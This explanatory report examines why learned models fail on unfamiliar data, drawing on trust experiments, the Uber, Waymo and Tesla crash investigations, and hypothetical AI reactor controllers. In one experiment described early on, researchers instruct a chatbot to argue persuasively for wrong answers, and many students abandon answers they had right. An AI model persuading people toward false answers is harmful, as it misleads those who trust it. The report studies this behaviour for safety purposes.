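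Poor AI advice may even make people rely on it more. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, poor AI performance in the chess study lowered players' self-confidence, which drove whether they accepted the advice.

Expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. Liu also reanalysed a study in which 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology judged 24 cases with AI advice, which was wrong in five cases. On those five, their accuracy fell from 51.0 percent before the advice to 43.9 percent after it. In a similar study of 244 non-experts judging art, it fell from 51.2 to 34.0 percent. The tasks differ too much to credit the smaller drop to expertise alone. In the art study, people who were misled less by wrong advice also did worse when the advice was right, which suggests general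 scepticism more than an ability to spot errors.

### What a good record does

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports four experiments on how people learn whether to trust an AI adviser. In the third, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For each student, the chatbot argued either for the right answer on all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer on all four. The researchers randomly chose which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which students had answered correctly with 95 percent confidence on average, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to that answer.

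| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who were told the correct answers learned to resist a chatbot that gave bad advice. When students were not told the answers, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. The authors conclude that people need prompt feedback to calibrate their trust, and note that they do not get it in many real settings.

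The top left figure is the most relevant to unfamiliar data. These students had confirmed that the adviser was reliable, and two-thirds of them then gave up a right answer on its advice. A model that does well for months in familiar conditions and then fails in new ones puts its users in the same position, and the feedback from those months makes the first failure harder to catch.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade, which a warning light or a steering system does not do. Another part of the same experiment is closer to those systems because some students saw only one line stating the supposed correct answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25 percent switched after a good record and 6 percent after a bad one. The record still had an effect, but far fewer students switched than after a conversation with the chatbot. None of these experiments tested pilots or reactor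 operators, who train on their equipment and follow written procedures, so the percentages do not carry over to a cockpit or a control room.

Lu and Yin (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*) found in three randomized experiments that when people get little feedback on a model's performance, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. This agreement is a poor guide to how well the model handles unfamiliar cases, because the questions people feel sure about are often common ones, and a model has the most training examples of common cases.

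Better displays and tutorials have done little to help people reject wrong AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which richer displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it when it was right, but did not detectably change how often they overrode it when it was wrong. In another study that Liu reanalysed, 249 people answered logical reasoning questions with AI advice, and some of them took a tutorial. Those who had misjudged their own ability judged it more accurately after the tutorial, but the tutorial made little difference to accuracy on questions with wrong advice.

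### Are physics-based models more trusted?

Supporters of physical priors often argue that users will trust a model more if they can understand it. An engineer can read the braking formula v²/(2μg), see that it depends on grip, and ask where the value of μ came from. Nobody can check a network's thousands of parameters that way. This is a strong argument about checking a model before use, because a careful engineer would have noticed that the grip value came from dry roads.

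Finding out whether users trust physics-based models more, or more appropriately, requires experiments on users. None of the experiments above compared a physics-based model with a purely learned one. The nearest evidence comes from Liu, Lai and Tan, whose models were simple enough to show participants how much each factor counted. Some participants could also change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They found the assistance more useful on the two defendant tasks than people with a fixed explanation did, but they made no better decisions and followed wrong predictions no less often.

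Pilot interviews with 15 people help to explain this distrust. Participants tended to reject the model when its reasons clashed with their intuition. One asked why a violent offence made the model more likely to predict that a defendant would keep to the terms of release. People used the explanation to check whether the model agreed with them, which does not show whether it was right. Physical laws may be easier to accept, since drivers already expect faster cars to need more room to stop. But agreement with intuition can also mislead. The braking model fitted on dry roads still shows a correct equation in the rain, and the stopping distance it predicts is far too short. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly expected that transparency could make people more willing to use an algorithm, or less willing if it made the algorithm's errors obvious.

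The argument also applies only to models that people can read. A large network trained to respect a physical equation still has parameters that no user can interpret, and so does a learned correction added to a formula. In those cases the physics might improve the predictions without giving users any way to tell when to doubt them.

### An informed public

The National Academies committee says it does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with machine learning components. It defines building trust as keeping the public informed of the risks and benefits. It also wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, rather than have safety investigated after accidents. The committee notes that in medical imaging, machine learning often advises a practitioner who remains responsible for the patient. It considers this arrangement generally inconsistent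 with many safety-critical systems, where engineers should assure safety without relying on human intervention. The dermatology results support the committee's caution.

Jonathan How, an MIT engineer on the committee, said in a webinar that openness about incidents, including near misses, is essential to building and maintaining trust (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). Incident reports could supply some of the feedback that students in the chatbot experiment needed. They could also provoke the reaction that Dietvorst and colleagues measured, in which people abandoned the better forecaster after seeing its errors. Publishing the human record alongside the model's may not prevent this, because most people in those experiments who saw both records saw the model do better and still avoided it.

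## How do failures on unfamiliar data arise in transport?

Much of the public evidence on how learned models fail in traffic comes from automated cars, because US regulators investigate their crashes and publish the findings. In some cases the software misinterpreted a scene and, for example, drove between cones that closed a lane. In others it misjudged something physical, such as how far its cameras could see through dust. Physical knowledge could help more with physical errors than with errors of interpretation, though one death involved both.

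### From sensor to brake

Software for automated driving usually works in four stages. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a label, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed that avoid those positions, and control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some systems combine several stages in one network, which must still do the work of each.

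An error in perception passes down this chain because each stage works from the previous stage's output, often without a measure of its uncertainty. Suppose perception labels a ladder lying in the road as a lane marking. Prediction then forecasts no movement, planning sets a course over the ladder, and control follows that course accurately, so the car drives over the ladder even though all three later stages worked correctly given their input.

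A correct label that arrives late can be as dangerous as a wrong one. A car at 45 mph covers about 20 metres a second and needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If perception labels the ladder correctly from 60 metres away, the car has about a second and a half before it must brake. If the label changes back and forth for two seconds first, the car has only 20 metres left to brake and hits the ladder at about 25 mph.

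Unfamiliar scenes are especially likely to cause such errors. The National Academies committee notes that developers often have to train models on simulated examples of rare and dangerous situations because real ones are hard to collect. These simulations differ from the road in ways that can lower the model's accuracy.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The place, the weather and the speed were all within the operational design domain that Uber had set.

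Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency for transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
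| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

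The sensors detected her in good time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer calculate which way she was moving. It then treated her as stationary or assigned her the usual behaviour for the new label. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane rather than cross it.

The software also gave people outside crosswalks no goal, so it did not expect them to cross. It could still have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross, but only while it kept labelling her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The investigators concluded that the design did not account for jaywalkers.

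Using these predictions, the software planned at 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around what it took to be a stationary object. That path was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later, and avoiding a collision now required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such emergencies, because it was concerned about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. The car did not alert the operator during that second. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded a warning and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

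A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been early enough for the car to stop before hitting her. Uber's limits allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² every second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph stops in about 42 metres, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. Hard braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have reduced the collision speed to about 14 mph. This assumes that the brakes took a fifth of a second to respond and that the car could then brake at 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity, as the police estimated for that road.

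Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking system, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It would have acted much like a safety filter, a separate component that can override a learned controller.

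The safety board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. The board also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Engineers had written the rules about discarded positions and crosswalks, so the crash is only partly a case of a learned model failing on unfamiliar data. Changing labels are to be expected when an object falls between a classifier's categories, and the rules made each change harmful.

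Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber made that estimate after studying this crash, so it gives little information about how the system would handle other unusual pedestrians.

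### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). One of the company's engineering directors pointed out that construction and police activity can differ on freeways.

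Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The report also says that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction.

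Waymo said its software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first fault is a perception error, and the second is a planning error, which can occur even if the car has detected every cone. Planning software commonly assigns each possible path a penalty and picks the path with the lowest one. If crossing a line of cones had a hypothetical penalty of 5 points and braking in front of fast traffic had a penalty of 8, the car would cross the cones.

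Waymo's recall of 3,871 cars was a software update. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher among hazards and slowed a car when it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

Waymo's next filing listed eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. On 6 November, before the last three incidents, Waymo had already restricted where its cars could drive, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

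California's Department of Motor Vehicles singled out two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

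On 11 November the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" in a statement quoted in Kelety's (2026) *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also stopped its driverless freeway rides in other states.

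On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car started moving again and collided with a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. It finished updating the cars on 6 November and knew of no other collision with this cause.

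A similar fault occurred around school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began asking whether the update had worked, since most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the update was in place.

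The National Academies committee says that systems in open environments must keep detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. Waymo's recalls roughly follow this cycle. The repeat incidents suggest that the cycle has a limit. Engineers can test an update on closures they have already seen, but the next closure may combine cones, signs and patrol cars in a new way.

### Glare, dust and floodwater

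Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to rely on cameras alone, without radar. It added software meant to detect when the camera image has deteriorated and warn the driver.

NHTSA examined nine crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's FSD, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that FSD had not detected common conditions that impaired its view, or had given no alert until immediately before the crash. In many of the crashes, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). According to Tesla's own analysis, a later version of the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine.

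In March 2026 NHTSA moved the inquiry to the stage it must complete before seeking a recall. In July it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. In the letter, the agency asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in such conditions. It also requests material on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

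Physics supplies a clear rule for driving in poor visibility, which is that a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. If that distance is d, the reaction time is t and the grip is μ, then the speed v must satisfy

v × t + v²/(2μg) ≤ d

With a one-second reaction time, a wet-road grip of 0.4 and 50 metres of visibility, the highest safe speed is about 16 m/s, or 36 mph. At 67 mph the car would need about 145 metres to stop. But the formula only helps if the software has a realistic value for the visibility distance, d. If dust cuts visibility to 50 metres and the software still uses 200, 67 mph is within the formula's limit.

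Optics could help estimate d. In even fog, an object's contrast fades exponentially with distance, so a car could estimate the visibility from how faint known objects appear in its camera images. Glare does not follow that law. Radar would still detect a car ahead through fog or dust, but it is an additional sensor, not a physical prior, which only makes better use of the measurements a car already has.

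On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo responded by not operating its cars at places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

Simple mechanics shows why slowing down is not enough. A watertight car that weighs 2,200 kg and has a floor area of 9 square metres would float once the water rose about 24 centimetres above its floor. At 12 centimetres, the tyres would carry half their usual load, so the car would have half its usual grip and need twice the distance to stop. A planner that used this calculation would not enter deep water at any speed. It would still need the depth, which is hard to see in muddy water, but it could stop whenever the depth was unknown.

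Another recent crash may have involved both a road closure and a driver who relied too much on the software. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares closing a freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

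### What a good average leaves open

Waymo's overall record is good. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have, Fortune reported that November. Potter also cites a figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes. Both figures come from Waymo, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

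For someone choosing a ride across town, this average is good evidence. It says much less about rare conditions, because it weights each condition by how many miles the cars drive in it. Take human drivers' injury crash rate as 1 in all conditions. Suppose a robotaxi's rate is 0.16 on 99.9 percent of its miles and 20 on the remaining 0.1 percent. Its average is

0.999 × 0.16 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.18

which is 82 percent below the human rate, although the car is twenty times as dangerous as a person in the rare condition. Nothing suggests that Waymo's cars are that bad in construction zones, but the average cannot rule it out.

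The closure incidents alone provide little evidence about collision risk. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 entries of October and November. If each entry had the same independent chance of a collision, that record would still be compatible with a chance as high as 24 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The public could also take driverless freeway rides for only about seven months of the period covered by the 270 million miles, and Waymo restricted those rides for part of that time.

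Every car in a fleet may run the same software, so an unfamiliar scene can cause a cluster of similar failures on a single day, whereas human errors differ from driver to driver. On 18 May, for example, seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake in one metropolitan area. A long-run average spreads such a cluster over millions of uneventful miles. The shared software also lets a company correct every car quickly, if the correction works.

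### Which failures could physics have prevented?

WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes University of San Francisco professor Billy Riggs as saying that automated cars are safer than human drivers but often cannot understand context. His remark fits the closures well. Failures of meaning are mistakes about what something signifies or what people intend, while failures of physics are mistakes about quantities such as motion, grip, depth or visibility.

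| Case | Kind of failure | What physical knowledge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Both | Tracking by motion, whatever the label |
| Closed freeway lanes | Meaning | Very little |
| Officer's hand signal | Meaning | That the officer is still there |
| School buses | Meaning | Nothing |
| Flooded road | Physics | A safe depth, if the car can estimate depth |
| Tesla in poor visibility | Physics | A safe speed, if the software can estimate visibility |

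A closed lane is often flat, dry and empty, so even a perfect model of tyres and brakes would give a planner no reason to avoid it. Physics could help the car avoid a worker it had detected, and a lower speed would make any collision less severe, but the laws of motion do not link a row of cones to an instruction to keep out. That link is a human convention that designers have to supply through examples, maps or written rules.

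Physical knowledge could have provided only part of what the car needed to avoid the hand-signal collision. A model with the knowledge that solid bodies still exist when hidden would have continued to account for the officer while a truck blocked the view. But the car would also have needed traffic rules to determine whether the officer's last signal still applied.

The Tempe crash is the best case for physical knowledge. Two position readings a second apart are enough to estimate an object's speed and direction, whether it is a bicycle or a person. The software did not need to know that people sometimes cross away from crosswalks, because the woman was already crossing. But predicting everyone's path from motion alone would cause false alarms, since people who walk towards a kerb usually stop there. Uber held back emergency braking because of false alarms, so a system that tracks objects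 by motion still needs some model of what people intend.

In each of these cases, the failure began in what the software detected, how it interpreted the scene or what it decided to do. None began later in the chain, with a misjudgement of how the car would respond to its own steering or brakes. Vehicle-dynamics models predict that response, and it is where physical laws are easiest to write down.

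## How could such failures arise in the control of a nuclear reactor?

A reactor controller mainly has to predict how the reactor will respond to a command, rather than interpret cones or hand signals as a self-driving car does. Physicists can write down most of the laws that govern this response. But a power reactor almost never leaves its normal conditions, so a learned model would have little real data about any others. US plants use AI mainly for documents, so most of the control failures described below are hypothetical.

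### What AI does in nuclear plants today

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance in 2026 to use AI in their operations, and most did, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The main example is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which finds and summarises documents. Atomic Canyon (2026), the company that built it, describes one tool that answers plain-language questions with citations and another that searches records of past events at plants. A third tool, for troubleshooting, is still in development.

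Errors in a plant's documents can affect safety too. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, is working with Microsoft on software that drafts the engineering and safety analysis reports plants submit for licences. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, criticise the use of language models for such work. If a draft contains a wrong number and a tired reviewer accepts it, the plant could end up with a wrong operating limit.

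In January 2026 John Wagner, director of Idaho National Laboratory (INL), told the House of Representatives that the laboratory's Prometheus project would demonstrate a reactor "operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that a US Energy Department scientist presented a similar vision at a symposium in December 2025. By February, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) was promising "human-in-the-loop workflows" instead. It used the same phrase in July, when the Energy Department awarded Prometheus $60 million over three years, subject to appropriations (Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026)). The reactor designer X-energy (2026), one of the project's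 32 partners, refers to "semi-autonomous operation". None of these phrases specifies which decisions a person would make.

The most advanced public trial took place at PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University that produces only enough power to run about ten microwave ovens, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a cloud service in Virginia worked together in real time. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand. The team first adjusted the reactor's power through an automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a score.

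The system moved one auxiliary rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and the reactor's own safety controls could override it. The trial therefore shows that a learned model can make small corrections to a real reactor in ordinary conditions, but it gives almost no evidence about unfamiliar ones. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* explains that the engineers are interested in this kind of control partly because one distant control centre could run many small reactors. Such a centre would have fewer people to notice when something looks odd.

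### How a reactor responds to its rods

A reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium-235. Each split, or fission, also releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The others escape from the core or end up in material that doesn't split (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, 2025). Power stays steady when each fission causes, on average, one more. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers the power and pulling them out raises it.

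Engineers measure the imbalance as reactivity, ρ = (k − 1)/k, where k is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. Reactivity is zero at steady power and positive when power is growing.

Most neutrons from a fission emerge at once, and in a water-cooled reactor they cause the next fission after about 20 millionths of a second. If all neutrons did this, a reactivity ρ of 0.001 would multiply the power by 2.7 every fiftieth of a second. Control is possible because a small fraction β, about 0.0065, emerges seconds later, when certain fragments of the split atoms decay. As long as ρ stays below β, the chain reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so their delay slows it.

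Two equations describe the process. Let P be the power, C the stock of fragments that have yet to release their neutrons, Λ the 20-millionths-of-a-second delay and λ the rate at which the fragments decay, about 0.08 per second if one figure stands for all types of fragment. Then

dP/dt = ((ρ − β)/Λ) × P + λC

dC/dt = (β/Λ) × P − λC

Because Λ is so small, P adjusts almost instantly until the right side of the first equation is close to zero, which gives P = λΛC/(β − ρ). Putting this into the second equation gives

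dC/dt = (λρ/(β − ρ)) × C

The number of fragments, and the power with it, therefore grows at the rate λρ/(β − ρ). This rate rises faster and faster as ρ approaches β, because the denominator shrinks toward zero.

Suppose a model is trained on small adjustments, with reactivities up to 0.001, and its predicted growth rate stays proportional to reactivity above that range. The table compares its predictions with the formula's.

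| Reactivity | True growth rate (per second) | Proportional prediction | True time to double | Predicted time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 | 48 s | 48 s |
| 0.002 | 0.0356 | 0.0291 | 19 s | 24 s |
| 0.003 | 0.0686 | 0.0436 | 10 s | 16 s |
| 0.005 | 0.2667 | 0.0727 | 2.6 s | 9.5 s |

A neural network that learned the curve perfectly up to a reactivity of 0.001 and then continued in a straight line, as in the braking example, would do only slightly better. It would predict a rate of 0.049 at a reactivity of 0.003, again underestimating the danger.

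Rising fuel temperature makes this less dangerous, because hotter uranium fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which lowers the reactivity. A typical reduction is 0.000025 per degree Celsius, so a 40-degree rise in fuel temperature cancels a reactivity of 0.001. The table therefore describes only the first moments after a disturbance in a reactor at full power. It applies for longer during startup, when the fuel hardly warms.

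The PUR-1 reactor's output is so low that temperature feedback can play little part. Data from PUR-1 alone would therefore teach a controller almost nothing about this effect, which dominates in a power station.

The response to a rod movement also depends on conditions that a power reading doesn't measure. A rod has more effect when its tip moves through the middle of the core than near the ends. The strength of the temperature feedback changes as the fuel ages. After a cut in power, xenon, a strong neutron absorber, builds up for several hours. The same command at the same power can therefore have different results a few hours apart. A model without those inputs would have the same problem as the braking model that had no measurement of ice.

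### Why the data leave out accidents

Nuclear power stations run at or near full power for most of the year, and engineers design them so that faults rarely develop, so years of records from a plant that is working normally contain mostly similar days. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, involved different reactor designs and different causes. They are far too few to train a model, and nobody can deliberately cause more to collect data.

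Developers train on simulators instead. A simulator can produce thousands of accidents, but only of the kinds that somebody thought to include. Real accidents often combine several faults. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed, although it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. A gauge also indicated a high water level in one part of the system. In normal operation, that reading meant there was plenty of water, so the operators reduced the emergency cooling while the core was running short. Like the skin-cancer network with surgical ink, they had learned a pattern that stopped holding.

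A simulator can also be wrong about the plant, as driving simulations can be about the road. INL plans to check its simulations against two of its own reactors, NRAD and MARVEL. NRAD produces 300 kilowatts of heat and MARVEL will produce 85, compared with about 3 million in a large power station. Hale (2026) reported in *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* that the laboratory expected MARVEL to reach its first stable chain reaction in December 2026. MARVEL's coolant is a liquid mixture of sodium and potassium, so the reactor can't provide data about water boiling around hot fuel. Measurements from small reactors can test parts of a simulation, but applying the results to a large water-cooled plant is itself an extrapolation.

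The review by Zhang and colleagues concludes that machine learning models in reactor physics need to generalise better.

### A test in simulation

In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to move control rods and measured its performance. They generated examples with KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. Each example consisted of a starting power, a target power and a command for two groups of rods, called banks. The command gave a position, a time and a speed for each bank.

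The model first learned what valid commands look like from data without the power figures, and then learned which command to give for each change in power. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of tests. For each size of training set, they ran 2,000 new cases, feeding the model's command to the simulator and checking the final power. The table shows the percentage of cases that ended close enough to the target.

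| Training examples | Within 1% | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 36.9 | 61.5 |
| 10,000 | 26.2 | 83.9 | 96.0 |
| 100,000 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 100 |

More data clearly helped within these conditions. For comparison, a simple rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change got within 5 percent in 40.7 percent of cases. A version tuned separately for six kinds of change did so in 75.8 percent, and most of its failures were on large cuts in power. Lee and colleagues say that neither rule represents the best conventional control, so the comparison shows only that the task isn't trivial.

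All 53 of the largest model's misses came on requested changes of 10 percent or less. Some of those requests were so small that leaving the rods alone would have passed the 5 percent test. Nearly all the misses came from commands that moved both banks at once, which worked in only 23 of 75 attempts. Lee and colleagues interpret these attempts to mean that the model used two banks when it had to. That seems doubtful, because the model usually met much larger requests by moving one bank.

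The paper's figures for the worst errors conflict. It reports that the best model's largest error was below 2 percent, but also that 53 runs missed by more than 5 percent and that one run in a hundred missed by more than 7.22 percent. Every run was within 10 percent, but even with no failures in 2,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 670 at the 95 percent confidence level, far above the one-in-a-billion standard for critical subsystems.

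All these tests used conditions like those in training. Every run began with the same rod positions, and no equipment failed. The model's only inputs were the target and the starting power, which was always the same. If one rod bank had started in a different position or had jammed, the model would have received the same inputs and given the same command. Lee and colleagues state that the study does not cover abnormal operation, sensor faults or estimates of uncertainty, and they propose the model as one component among other safeguards.

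In the study, "closed-loop" means that the model gave one command and the simulator calculated the outcome, whereas the term usually describes a controller that keeps measuring the result and correcting itself. "Physical AI" means that the study used a physics simulator to evaluate the commands, but the model itself contains no physical equations and so has no physical prior.

### A stuck rod and a drifting sensor

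A hypothetical controller reads the reactor's power and coolant temperatures every second and moves the rods to hold a target power. Its developers trained it in a simulator where every rod moved as commanded and every sensor was accurate.

In the first case, operators ask for more power and the controller withdraws a group of rods, but one rod stays in place. The power comes out too low, so the controller withdraws the others further until the total is right. Power is now uneven across the core. If the quarter around the stuck rod produces 88 percent of its normal power, the other three quarters must produce 104 percent for the average to be 100, so they run hotter than intended.

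Existing equipment would probably detect a stuck control rod. Plants compare readings from detectors around the core, and in one common US design the usual limit is an imbalance of about 2 percent. But a controller that had never encountered a stuck rod might respond to the unusual temperatures by moving more rods, and its designers could not have predicted which ones.

In the second case, the rods work but a power sensor slowly drifts until it reads 5 percent low. The controller keeps the reading at 100 percent, so the true power rises to 105.3 percent. A conventional controller that relied on the same sensor would make the same mistake. The two controllers differ when the coolant temperature conflicts with the power reading. The coolant carries away heat equal to its flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature, so a rise that is normally 33 degrees would now be about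 34.7. A conventional controller handles this conflict by a rule that engineers can examine in advance. A learned controller, trained on readings that always agreed, might follow either reading or do something else.

As a simple check, a program can use the heat equation to calculate power from the coolant's flow and temperature and compare the result with the power sensor's reading. Plants already do this regularly to recalibrate their power sensors. The check needs accurate flow and temperature readings, so it helps when one sensor is faulty but may fail when several are.

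### What a separate shutdown system would stop

Power reactors have a protection system that works separately from the controller. When readings cross fixed thresholds, it cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. This shutdown doesn't depend on the cause of the abnormal readings or on the controller's commands.

This is effective against a controller that suddenly raises the power. By the equations above, a quick addition of reactivity multiplies the power almost at once by β/(β − ρ). If the threshold is 109 percent of full power, a typical value, and temperature feedback is ignored, a sudden reactivity of about 0.0005, less than a tenth of β, would reach it. The falling rods might then lower the reactivity to −0.05, which would cut the power from fission almost immediately to about 12 percent of full power, and it would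 keep falling.

However, a protection system that relied on the same drifting sensor as the controller would act only at a true power of about 115 percent instead of 109. Radioactive decay also keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. This heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of full power, about 200 megawatts in a large reactor, and the plant has to keep removing it. At Three Mile Island, the chain reaction stopped within seconds, but the core partly melted for lack of cooling. A learned model that controlled pumps or valves could therefore cause harm even after a successful shutdown.

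Slow losses of safety margin are harder to catch, because no single reading crosses a threshold. Engineers choose the thresholds by calculating what would happen if a fault occurred while the plant was running within its normal limits. If a controller has moved the plant outside those limits unnoticed, the calculation no longer applies. Using a second learned model to predict critical heat flux, the heat flow at which boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod effectively, could add to the problem.

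In an invented example of how such errors combine, the average heat flow from the fuel rods is 100 and the hottest rod runs at 150. A fault would raise that by a fifth, to 180, which appears safe because a model predicts that cooling fails at 200.

| Situation | Hottest rod during the fault | True point where cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 180 | 200 |
| Hottest rod 4% above plan | 187 | 200 |
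| Model's limit 10% too high | 180 | 182 |
| Both errors | 187 | 182 |

The fuel stays cooled if only one of these errors occurs, but not if both do. These figures leave out the allowances for uncertainty that real plants keep, which are based on known errors in measurements and calculations. A learned model working on unfamiliar inputs may make errors of a different size.

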